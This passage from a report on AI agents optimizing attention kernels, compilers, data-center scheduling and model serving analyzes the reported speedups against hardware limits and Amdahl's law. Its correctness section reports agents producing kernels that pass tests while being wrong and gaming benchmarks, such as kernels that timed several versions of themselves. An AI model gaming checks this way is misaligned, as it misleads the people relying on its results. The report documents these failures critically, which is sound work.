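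The supervision mattered more than the reference material. In shorter tests on two other kernels, the researchers switched off one component at a time. The resulting kernels took about 90% and 50% longer to run without supervision, but only 2% and 14% longer without the documents and reference code. The agent evidently did not depend on being given expert code, although Claude had presumably seen plenty of public GPU code in training.

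The final kernel did best on causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. On that task, it ran 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN library. On non-causal attention, where tokens draw on the whole input, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN at the longer input lengths, and any difference at shorter lengths was within measurement noise. The agent then spent 30 minutes adapting the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. The adapted kernel ran up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

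The researchers examined three of the agent's changes in detail, all of which concern the step that rescales the running output when a new tile contains a larger score than any before it. In FlashAttention-4, dedicated groups of threads called correction groups handle this step, while other groups multiply matrices, calculate softmax or load data.

- **Rescaling without a branch.** Version 19 of the agent's kernel checked whether any thread in a group needed to rescale, and skipped the step if none did. The check avoided some arithmetic, but the threads had to wait for one another each time. Version 20 always calculates the factor and uses 1 where no rescaling is needed. This also let the agent use a lighter instruction for keeping memory operations in order. Non-causal attention sped up by 8.1% and causal attention by 1.6%.
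- **Overlapping the pipeline.** The kernel works on two blocks of queries at once. In version 29, the correction groups waited until the chip had finished multiplying both blocks. In version 30, they start on the first block while the chip multiplies the second. The gains were 1.1% and 0.4%.
- **Rebalancing registers.** Registers hold the numbers that threads are currently working on, and each processor has a fixed budget of 2,048 of them to divide among its groups. Version 32 followed FlashAttention-4 and gave 192 to each of 8 softmax groups, 80 to each of 4 correction groups and 48 to each of 4 others. The correction groups ran out and spilled numbers into slower memory, while the softmax groups had registers to spare. Version 33 changed the split to 184, 88 and 56, which also adds up to 2,048. Non-causal attention sped up by 2.1%, and causal attention showed no measurable change.

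Each of these percentages is relative to the agent's own previous version, so they don't add up to its lead over FlashAttention-4. The register split is a purely local change, and the new way of rescaling is more or less local too. The overlap changes how the pipeline is organized, which makes it structural in Chen and colleagues' terms, but it is a small adjustment to a pipeline that FlashAttention-4 already had. As the researchers emphasize, the agent had to reason about several parts of the chip together to make these changes. That is expert-level tuning, which people who hold the savings view already expect AI to do extremely well.

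### Larger gains on less-tuned kernels

The same agent did far better on some other operations. The table gives the speed of its kernels relative to the best human-engineered reference for each operation, where 1 means equal speed.

| Operation | Reference kernel | Search time | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | Nvidia's cuDNN | 7 days | 1.00–1.04 |
| Causal attention | FlashAttention-4 | 7 days | 1.05–1.11 |
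| Triangle attention (protein structure) | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | 7 days | 1.05–1.06 |
| Low-precision matrix multiplication | OpenAI's Triton version | 24 hours | 1.10 |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 24 hours | 1.49 |
| Mixture-of-experts | FlashInfer-Bench | 24 hours | 1.60 |
| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | Flash Linear Attention | 7 days | up to 4.1 |

The agent's gain may depend on how much people had already optimized each kernel. Nvidia's engineers had tuned cuDNN for months. Gated DeltaNet is a much newer operation, and fewer people had optimized it for Blackwell.

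Gated DeltaNet is an alternative to ordinary attention. It keeps a running state of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so its arithmetic grows in proportion to input length instead of to its square. Human researchers designed that property, and the agent made the operation run faster. Ye and colleagues report a similar result for Kimi Delta Attention, another linear method. Without seeing the official kernel's code, their agent wrote one that ran 2.05 times as fast on average over six input shapes, and they checked it in a working system that served the Kimi-K3 model. Gains like these could affect which designs developers adopt, since a slow kernel can make a promising operation look worse than it is. Faster kernels could therefore lead indirectly to new abilities, though neither team tested this.

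How large a speedup appears depends on what researchers time. Ye and colleagues' agents also rewrote a mixture-of-experts kernel, which ran 6.2 times as fast as the reference when timed from the program that calls it, but only 1.2 times as fast when timed on the GPU alone. Most of the difference came from launching fewer separate jobs. The agents also cut the running time of a small matrix-multiplication kernel by 18 to 23%. When Ye and colleagues put that kernel into a system serving a large open model, throughput rose by at most 7.6% in one setup and did not measurably rise in another, because the kernel was only part of the work.

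### When agents change a kernel's structure

ForgeKernel, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, is designed to target structural changes. An architecture agent (Claude Fable 5.1) decides how to divide the work and arrange the data, and a coding agent (Claude Opus 5) writes the code. When progress stalls, the measurements go back to the architecture agent, which can change the plan. By default, the agents can run, time and disassemble the expert kernel they are trying to match, but they can't read its source code.

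Chen and colleagues tested ForgeKernel on 27 operations in 29 configurations on Nvidia chips. It matched or beat the reference kernel in 25 configurations, and its average speedup across all 29 was 1.10 times. (Averages in this section are geometric means, which suit ratios.) The average gain was 1.6% in the 22 configurations where the reference came from an expert library, and 39.4% in the 7 where another AI system had written it.

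Even the 1.6% is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report the best run for each configuration, which makes the system look better than it typically performs. But the runs against expert libraries aimed only for equal speed, so some may have stopped when they could still have gotten faster. To see how much further the system could go, Chen and colleagues used its own finished kernels as new references, with the source code hidden again. Two of these later rounds are examples of an agent making a structural change.

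One round optimized a kernel for attention with 16 query heads sharing a single set of keys and values. In the existing kernel, each team of threads processed one block of queries and then shut down. The architecture agent redesigned it so that each team stays active and takes one block after another. This alone made the kernel about 0.8% faster. But a team that stays active can load the next block's queries while it finishes the current one, and adding that step gained another 6.1%. With other changes, the whole round improved the kernel by 9.9%. A system that judged each edit by its immediate effect might well have abandoned the redesign after the first step.

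The other round concerned DeepSeek's sparse attention. The agents first gained about 4.5% within the old design and then got stuck. The architecture agent then tested a deliberately incomplete kernel that never stored its results, and performance changed by about 6%. This suggested that threads were wasting time at the boundaries between pieces of work, so the agent switched to a kernel that stays active and stores one result while it loads the next input. The round's final kernel performed 7.2% better than the previous kernel.

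These changes are structural, and the agents found them by diagnosing the kernels, without being told to make them. But the idea of keeping threads active was not new. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* cites research from 2023 and 2024 that used it for matrix multiplication and attention. The agents recognized where a known technique would help and worked out the details for a particular kernel, which is also how human engineers make most of their progress.

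An agent with no expert kernel to copy or measure sometimes did better still. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, ForgeKernel's version of Gated DeltaNet ran 1.5% slower than the expert kernel. A general-purpose agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, given a plain statement of the goal, 24 hours and no reference kernel, wrote a version that beat the expert kernel by 82.6%. ForgeKernel then improved that version by a further 9.5%, for a total gain of about 100% over the expert kernel. Possible reasons are that the general-purpose agent had no target speed at which to stop and no existing design to anchor it.

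#### Why small improvements can stall

Several teams found that a search gets stuck if it only tries to improve its best kernel. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an autonomous agent to write an attention kernel for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. The agent had a profiler, documentation, reference code and a memory for lessons. After 133 steps, its kernel was only about half as fast as FlashAttention-3. All the progress came in the first 35 steps, and every later attempt was a local edit of the same design. The agent had recorded in its memory that a hardware limit prevented further gains in one case, although FlashAttention-3 did not hit that limit. Each new session started with that conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

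Oliaro and colleagues then tried a simpler agent and had a person ask it short questions when it stalled or said it had finished. One question was whether a supposed register limit was real. On the same 26 tests, this agent reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. The person wrote no kernel code but knew which measurements to ask for. The comparison is imperfect because each approach ran only once and the simpler agent had already spent two days on a related kernel. Still, it suggests that in mid-2026 an agent could benefit more from a person questioning its conclusions than from better tools.

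Their later kernel for Blackwell ran 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 across 124 test cases. Most of the difference between this result and AVO's 10.5% comes from the test cases, which include many short inputs and unusual settings in which FlashAttention-4 is slow. The kernel was on average 7% faster than the fastest available kernel in each case, which was usually cuDNN. Several of the decisive gains came from outside the kernel, including the removal of an unnecessary copy on the host computer that had taken about 38 microseconds per call.

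Amazon's system, described in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps every correct kernel in an archive, including slow ones, and lets a language model choose which to develop further, so that the search can get unstuck. Qu, Wang and colleagues applied it to the 235 problems of Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench benchmark, using Claude Opus 5.5. For 75 of the final kernels, the search had at some point built on a kernel more than 10% slower than the best found so far.

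In the most striking case, a language-model layer, the best kernel so far ran at 9.71 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline. The system then rewrote the attention part to use Blackwell's specialized matrix hardware directly, and the speed fell to 1.52 times the baseline. The next attempt fixed a shortage of registers and reached 7.10 times. A third moved the new attention code into the earlier best kernel and reached 13.97. Descendants of the slow kernel eventually reached 27.36, while the best kernel from any other line reached 24.87. The redesign was therefore worth about 10% in the end, which is useful but much smaller than the early gains.

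Qu and colleagues also tested how much the model's judgment contributed by comparing the model that chooses directions with a fixed search formula on 38 problems. The model did better on 35 of them given equal time, but on only 15 given an equal number of attempts. Its advantage came from keeping more agents busy, which produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and not from choosing better directions. This fits Lambert's picture of AI as very good at hill climbing. With more than a thousand agents running at once, Qu and colleagues concluded that progress depended on how quickly they could get reliable measurements, not on the number of agents.

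### A comparison with human engineers

Engineers at Meta and Colfax Research also worked on the rescaling step in 2026, and found a way to remove it. They describe the method in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, a draft from September. FlashAttention has to rescale because the number it subtracts from the scores is the largest so far, which can change. But subtracting any number m from the whole row leaves the weights unchanged:

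e^(Sⱼ − m) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ − m) = e^(Sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Sₖ)

The factor e^(−m) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so m doesn't have to be the maximum. If the kernel fixes m before it starts and never updates it, the running output never needs rescaling, and the threads no longer have to coordinate over m. For causal attention, the engineers instead take m from the first block of each row, check for numerical problems as they go and recompute any tile that fails.

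Across 24 test cases, the resulting kernels were 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average. Non-causal attention gained 13.0% in the forward pass and 10.4% in the backward pass. Causal attention gained 8.0% in the backward pass but lost 1.5% in the forward pass, where AVO's agent gained 5 to 10.5%. The speedup also comes with some loss of accuracy. In the worst non-causal case, the error in the query gradients was about six times that of FlashAttention-4, though still within the tolerance the engineers set. Scores far outside the expected range can produce invalid numbers.

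The draft gives no indication of whether AI was used, so the fixed shift can't count as an AI discovery, but it still indicates what experts achieve on the same chip. Their change goes deeper than AVO's because it removes rescaling, while the agent only reduced the overhead of rescaling. An earlier method called FlashDecoding++ had already used a fixed shift for generating text, and the Meta and Colfax engineers extended it to training. On this evidence, the best human work and the best AI work on attention kernels in 2026 both applied known ideas in new places, with gains of about the same size.

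### Whether the kernels are correct

A faulty kernel rarely crashes. It usually returns plausible but wrong numbers, which could spoil a training run without anyone noticing. Developers can't check all the code by reading it, since half of the kernels in Amazon's project were longer than about 7,000 lines. They rely on tests instead, but the agents have repeatedly come up with incorrect kernels that pass.

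The most common problem is a kernel that works only on the inputs it was tested on. One of Amazon's early kernels ran 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed every official test, but failed on other input sizes because its rounding errors grew with the length of the calculation. The repaired version was 4.17 times as fast as the baseline. Oliaro and colleagues had a kernel that passed all 40 of their original tests but failed 6 of the 58 in a wider set for the same operation, with some outputs wrong by factors of more than 100.

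Agents also find ways to score well without writing a better kernel. The SOL-ExecBench team rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions for this reason, according to Qu and colleagues. In Amazon's project, some kernels timed several versions of themselves when first used and picked the fastest. Qu and colleagues banned the practice, and removing it from one kernel reduced that kernel's speed by 6%. They also cite a stricter re-test of an older benchmark, KernelBench, in which the best model's average fell from 1.43 times the speed of the PyTorch reference to 0.88 times.

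Other obstacles appear only when developers try to use the code. Three versions of one Amazon kernel failed because they took too long to compile. *KernelBrain* (Che and Peng, 2026) lists errors in the output, noisy timings and stalled searches as the recurring barriers to production use.

These problems reduce the gains but don't erase them. The kernel that Amazon's team had to slow down to a speedup of 4.17 times later reached 15.2 times, well above the speedup of the faulty version. The benchmark's checks accepted a correct kernel for all 235 problems, but Qu and colleagues say that testing can't prove correctness for every input. The formal verification tools they looked at could not model Blackwell's newest instructions.

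Some AI-written kernels are also starting to be used in practice. Che and Peng used one of their kernels for a type of convolution in a deployed model. Ye and colleagues submitted four changes to FlashInfer, an open-source library for running language models. With one of the new kernels, two large open models produced exactly the same text as before.

### Whether any kernel has changed how cost grows

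None of the AI-written kernels above changes how time or memory grows with input length, as FlashAttention did for memory. A kernel whose running time grew more slowly would have a larger speed advantage on longer inputs. But at 64K and 128K tokens, AVO's kernels were 1.1 to 3.4% faster than FlashAttention-4, about the same as their average lead of 2 to 3% across all the lengths the researchers tested.

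In Cao and colleagues' worked example, the agent decided to process 16 attention heads together because they shared the same compressed keys and values. It estimated that this would cut memory traffic 16-fold compared with handling each head separately. The saving is large, but it depends on the number of heads, not on the length of the input. Gated DeltaNet does scale better with input length than ordinary attention, but people designed it that way.

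Very large speedups over a benchmark's baseline are also poor evidence of a better method, because the baseline may be slow. One of Amazon's kernels ran 1,062 times as fast as its baseline, and one of ForgeKernel's attention kernels ran 159 times as fast as its own, but ForgeKernel's average gain over expert libraries was only 1.6%.

Such a change is unlikely in ordinary attention. FlashAttention already made memory use linear in sequence length, and a kernel could reduce the quadratic arithmetic only by computing something other than ordinary attention. The correctness check in a kernel agent's loop rejects any kernel whose output differs too much from the reference. An agent that could also change the model would not face this restriction, but its discoveries would no longer be systems optimizations.

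Another obstacle, which is easier to remove, is that these systems are scored on speed at a fixed set of input sizes. The agent in *AVO*, for example, optimized for four lengths between 4K and 32K tokens. A kernel agent judged on speed at short lengths would have rejected Rabe and Staats's linear-memory program, which was slower than standard attention wherever both fit on the chip. Developers could instead reward an agent for the longest input that fits in memory, or for the cheapest chip that can handle a given input. They would then be searching for the kind of change that made FlashAttention important.

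## What AI has found in matrix multiplication, compilers and scheduling

AI systems now also improve the software around kernels, which decides how to cut up a matrix before a kernel multiplies it, translates programs into chip instructions, and chooses which machine runs each job. Some companies use the results in production, so they can measure the savings across a whole training run or data center. AI-written changes that Google announced in 2025 shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1% and recovered 0.7% of its data-center compute. In 2026, a broader rewrite cut OpenAI's cost of running its models by 20%.

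### AlphaEvolve's results at Google

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores each version. AlphaEvolve then shows Google's Gemini language models some earlier programs with their scores, and the models propose edits. The test scores the new programs, and the best ones go into a database that supplies examples for later rounds. Thousands of attempts are enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions, so engineers can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single attempt.

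Google applied the system to four parts of its own infrastructure:

| Part | What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Gain | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Rule for choosing tile sizes | Rule written by experts | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Yes |
| Data-center scheduling | Rule for ranking machines | Google's production rule | 0.7% of compute recovered | Yes |
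| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Highly optimized circuit code | No figure | Yes, in a planned chip |
| Attention on GPUs | Edited the compiler's output | Unedited compiler output | Kernel 32% faster | Not reported |

Like FlashAttention, the first kernel divides large matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the compiler has packed into the kernel. Engineers could search for a good size each time the shapes changed, which interrupted research, or write a general rule, which took months. AlphaEvolve found a better rule in days by timing candidates on real TPUs. It used half of the matrix shapes that the team had collected from the kernel's users, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The rule only picks sizes, so it can't make the kernel compute a wrong answer.

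The scheduling rule reduces waste in Google's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if many of its processors are idle. When a job arrives, Google's scheduler finds the machines that could run it and ranks them. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score:

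score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more otherwise. The rule therefore favors machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would leave 56 GB of memory free with only 2 processors to use it.

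Google tested the rule in a simulation of past workloads, then on recent workloads that the search had not used, and finally on all its machines. The 0.7% figure comes from measurements after that rollout. Google had also considered a scheduler based on deep reinforcement learning, but the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year.

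Google would probably have got the savings from the circuit change without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the tools engineers use later in the design process found the same improvement independently, though AlphaEvolve found it earlier.

AlphaEvolve's attention speedup is measured against Google's own version of FlashAttention, not the best attention kernel available. Google's engineers write this version in a high-level kernel language, and a compiler called XLA translates it into GPU instructions in several stages. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that XLA produced for one configuration of an important transformer model. The kernel became 32% faster ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15% faster. Tests on random inputs checked each edit, and human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for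 every possible input.

Novikov and colleagues call the compiler's output "already highly optimized", but the baseline is still a compiler's version of Google's own kernel. They don't compare AlphaEvolve's result with the kernels that Dao and others wrote by hand for Nvidia chips, or with Nvidia's own library. Such expert code may leave less room for improvement. AVO's agent, for example, gained at most 10.5% over FlashAttention-4. AlphaEvolve's 32% gain means the compiler had left a good deal of speed unused, but it is little evidence of how AlphaEvolve would have done against the best attention code of 2025.

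The computer scientist Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, found the infrastructure gains impressive but said that Google had published too little for outsiders to evaluate them in depth. Davis also asked how much human time and computing the results had taken, and how many attempts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the net saving, although a 1% cut in the cost of training a frontier model probably saves many times what a few days of search cost.

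#### A method with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found the new one. This result did not contribute to the 23% speedup.

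Unlike the kernels in the last section, this method changes how the number of multiplications grows with matrix size. A program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and apply the same method recursively to multiply the blocks. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications then grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method and n³ for the ordinary one. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which need five rounds, the new method takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

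Davis, who claims no expertise in the area, doubts that AlphaEvolve's method has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. If the matrices contain only real numbers, as they do in most neural networks, the method as AlphaEvolve found it would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications, more than Strassen's 49. AI can evidently find exact methods in which the number of multiplications grows more slowly with matrix size, but this improvement was too small to matter for training models.

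### Why a 23% gain becomes 1%

Amdahl's law explains the gap between the two figures for the Gemini kernel. Suppose one part of a job takes a share p of the total time, and engineers make that part run s times as fast. The whole job then runs S times as fast:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time the rest of the job takes, which stays the same. The saving, as a share of the original time, is p(1 − 1/s). For the Gemini kernel, s is 1.23 and the saving is 0.01, so p = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053. The kernel must have taken about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5%.

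The table gives the speedup of the whole job for different shares and kernel speedups.

| Kernel's share of the time | Kernel 1.1× as fast | 1.5× | 4× | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.82 | 2.50 |

Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast makes the whole job 1.25 times as fast if the kernel takes 60% of the running time, but only 1.02 times as fast if it takes 5%. This helps explain why FlashAttention mattered so much. In the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, it cut the running time by 34%. If it made attention 2 to 4 times as fast, attention must have taken 45 to 68% of the original time, roughly ten times the Gemini kernel's share. AVO's gain of 5 to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4 would speed up a whole job by only 3 to 6%, even if attention took 60% of the time.

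A kernel's share of the running time also depends on the job. Attention's arithmetic grows with the square of input length, while most of a transformer's other work grows in proportion to it, so attention takes a larger share on longer inputs. If attention takes 20% of the time at 8K tokens, it would take about two-thirds at 64K. The same 1.5-times speedup would speed up the whole job 1.29 times instead of 1.07. Faster attention therefore helps most with long inputs, although moving data between memories can take up much of the time there, as Fu and colleagues found at 80K tokens.

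The law assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. On a large cluster, calculation and data transfer overlap, so a faster kernel may finish early and wait for the network, which makes the real gain smaller than the formula predicts.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up any one part of a program, so engineers can get a large overall gain only by speeding up many parts. If AlphaEvolve had found 1.23-times speedups for ten kernels that each took 5% of training time, total training time would have fallen by about 9%.

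### Rules inside compilers

A compiler can produce that kind of broad gain, because one improved rule affects every program it compiles. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite such rules. The main test was function inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Inlining removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the result, but the copies can make the program larger. Finding the best set of calls to inline is impractical for a large program, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. The baseline was the inlining rule that engineers have refined over decades for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

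In Magellan, a language model writes the logic of a rule, and a separate tuning program finds good values for its numerical settings. Without this program, over 65% of attempts to write a complete rule were invalid, compared with 13% when the tuner was used.

After a day and a half of searching, Magellan found an inlining rule that made one of Google's internal search programs 5.23% smaller than LLVM's rule did. Across more than ten production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. The rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's. One of its main strategies is to inline any function that the program calls only once, since the compiler can then delete the original copy.

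But Google already used a neural network that made these choices better than LLVM's rule, shrinking the same production programs by an average of 8.52%. The new rule improved on that by about a quarter of a percentage point, and its code is short and readable and needs no neural network inside the compiler.

Making programs faster was much harder than making them smaller. Chen and colleagues measured how quickly clang, a large compiler built on LLVM, ran when compiled with each inlining rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlines anything, and its search stalled with clang running 2.4% slower than it did under LLVM's rule. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and had not beaten LLVM's rule after about a week. It beat LLVM's rule by 0.61% when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule.

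The other results were mixed. For register allocation, the choice of which numbers a processor keeps in its fastest storage, Magellan's simple rule was 0.15% behind the human-designed one. In XLA, Google's compiler for AI models, Magellan improved a step that chooses among equivalent versions of a calculation by 7%, measured by estimated computing cost. It also matched the leading entries in a contest on dividing a model's work among many chips. These XLA tasks are the most relevant to AI, since LLVM's inlining rules mainly affect ordinary programs on ordinary processors.

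Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May of that year, lists further results from the same system:

- **Chip circuits.** Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of TPUs, and has built one of its unusual circuit designs into the chip.
- **Cache replacement.** AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data to discard when fast memory fills up. The search took two days, compared with months for earlier human efforts.
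- **Database storage.** Spanner, Google's large database, periodically merges its files, so it writes more data to storage than its users send. AlphaEvolve improved the merging rules and reduced this extra writing ratio by 20%.
- **Compilers.** New compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%, which is probably the Magellan result.

Google DeepMind doesn't report an overall saving for any of these results, so they are hard to compare with the 1% and 0.7% that it announced the previous year. The 20% is a reduction in one kind of work inside a database, and Amdahl's law limits the overall gain from it, as it does for a kernel. The saving reported for the cache result is in engineers' time.

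### Models that improve their own serving

The largest published savings come from inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, April 2026) described how Codex, the company's coding agent, changed the way OpenAI divides work on its chips. The old system split requests into a fixed number of chunks on each chip, which suited some mixtures of large and small requests better than others. Codex analyzed several weeks of real traffic and wrote rules that adjust the split, which made token generation more than 20% faster.

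Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, had rewritten the production kernels and looked for work that the system could avoid, do in advance or do in parallel. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, this cut the end-to-end cost of serving by 20%.

The other change involved speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks all the guesses at once. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model, launched and supervised the training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. Token generation became more than 15% more efficient, and the main model is still responsible for the text because it checks every guess. OpenAI also reports that better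 load balancing "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number.

Under Amdahl's law, a 1.5-times speedup would have to apply to 60% of the work to produce the 20% saving, so GPT-5.6 Sol evidently improved much of the system rather than one small kernel. The only baseline, however, is the previous version of OpenAI's system, and outsiders can't tell how well engineers had tuned it. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a 20% saving equals about two months of growth, and Google's 1% saving equals less than three days.

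These reports also bear on whether developers use efficiency gains to offer better models or to lower prices for customers. OpenAI says it served GPT-5.5 with the same delay per token as GPT-5.4, although more capable models are often slower. By that account, the efficiency gains helped OpenAI offer a more capable model without adding delay. With GPT-5.6, the company emphasized lower prices and wider access. GPT-5.5 fits the unlocking view better, while GPT-5.6 fits the savings view, and OpenAI released both within three months.

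Some other recent figures are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Harris reported in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that a fast mode of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to 8 times as fast as the standard mode. In the article, OpenAI's inference lead says Astra can write high-performance kernels for Nvidia chips, but Harris doesn't say how much of the speedup comes from them. A fast mode can also cost more to run. GPT-5.5's fast mode was 1.5 times as fast at 2.5 times the price.

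Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* compares AI and human work on a whole forward pass, the calculation that turns a model's input into its next token. The company's engineers had written megakernels, which combine many operations into one program. Its AI agents then rewrote and merged the kernels, and their version generated 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than the 1,649 from the engineers' version. This gain is measured end to end, so it already includes the effect of Amdahl's law. But the test used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Small models probably spend a larger share of their running time in the gaps between kernels, which merging removes, so the gain may be smaller for large models.

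The largest speedups come from a test that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*. The company gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

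This is also a speedup of a whole program, and it is far larger than any production saving that Google or OpenAI has reported, probably because of the starting code. If one person can make a program four times as fast in a working day, little effort had gone into optimizing it. Companies have much stronger reasons to optimize the code behind their largest training runs, so Claude would presumably speed it up far less.

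## How much speed is left to find

Even a perfect optimizer can only recover time that existing code wastes. The best published attention kernels for current chips waste little, since they already reach 70 to 80% of the chip's theoretical speed on long inputs. Code that few people have tuned and old kernels running on new chips waste far more.

### The ceiling for a single kernel

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it could do per second if its multiplication units never sat idle. Zadouri and colleagues derive the figure for Nvidia's B200, which has 148 processors. Each can do 8,192 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1,850 MHz:

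148 × 8,192 × 1,850 million ≈ 2,240 trillion operations per second

The hardware's peak speed is usually rounded to 2,250 trillion operations per second. No kernel that does the same arithmetic can run faster than this, so a kernel that reaches a fraction u of the peak can become at most 1/u times as fast. The best attention kernel in *AVO*, found by the seven-day agent search, reaches 1,668 trillion, or 74% of the peak, so it could become at most 1.35 times as fast. A whole training run would gain less, by Amdahl's law, because attention takes up only part of its running time.

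The peak depends on how much power the chip can draw. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives 2,250 trillion operations per second for a B200 at 1,000 watts. Exxact, a hardware vendor, lists 1,800 trillion for the B100, a 700-watt version. The agent's kernel would be at 93% of that lower peak, but Nvidia's researchers almost certainly ran it at or near 1,000 watts, because attention is much slower on a B200 with less power. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, FlashAttention-4 averaged 1,508 trillion operations per second on non-causal attention at 1,000 watts. On a similar benchmark with a 750-watt limit, it averaged 988 trillion.

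Even the 1.35 times speedup is probably out of reach. Dao reports that on the older A100, well-optimized matrix multiplication with no softmax step reached 80 to 90% of the peak. If attention on a B200 could match that, the agent's kernel could still get 8 to 21% faster.

The kernel that Meta and Colfax engineers built with a fixed softmax shift comes closer to the limit, reaching 79% of it, or 1,787 trillion operations per second. In a profile at 750 watts, its multiplication units were working for 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle time would make the kernel only about 4% faster at the same clock speed. The rest of the gap is presumably because the chip slows its clock to stay within its power limit. If the units were equally busy at 1,000 watts, the clock would have been running at about 1,530 MHz instead of 1,850. Better scheduling can't recover that difference,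 although a kernel that used less energy might let the clock run faster.

There is more speed left to find on short inputs than on long ones. In the Meta and Colfax engineers' tests, FlashAttention-4 reached 67% of the peak on causal attention at 32K tokens but only 32% at 1K. A kernel that reached the peak would be about 1.5 times as fast at 32K and 3 times as fast at 1K. But attention takes a smaller share of the running time on short inputs, and models could handle 1K tokens before FlashAttention existed, so speedups there are more likely to save money than to make anything new possible.

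### New chips reopen the gap

The table shows the highest forward-pass utilization reported for each kernel, along with the largest further gain that the ceiling would allow.

| Kernel | Chip | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Utilization | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 312 | 30–50% | 2.0–3.3× |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | 73% | 1.4× |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | 35% | 2.8× |
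| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 75% | 1.3× |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 71% | 1.4× |
| AVO's kernel | B200 | 2,250 | 74% | 1.35× |
| Fixed-shift kernel | B200 | 2,250 | 79% | 1.3× |

Dao used FlashAttention-2 to train GPT-style models at 72% of the A100's peak speed, counting all of the model's arithmetic. On the H100, the same code reached only 35% of peak. FlashAttention-2 used an older multiplication instruction that, according to *FlashAttention-3*, can reach only about two-thirds of the H100's peak. Switching to the new instructions raised the speed from 350 trillion operations per second to 540–570 trillion. Running softmax at the same time as the multiplications then raised it to 640–660 trillion, and the best result was 740 trillion.

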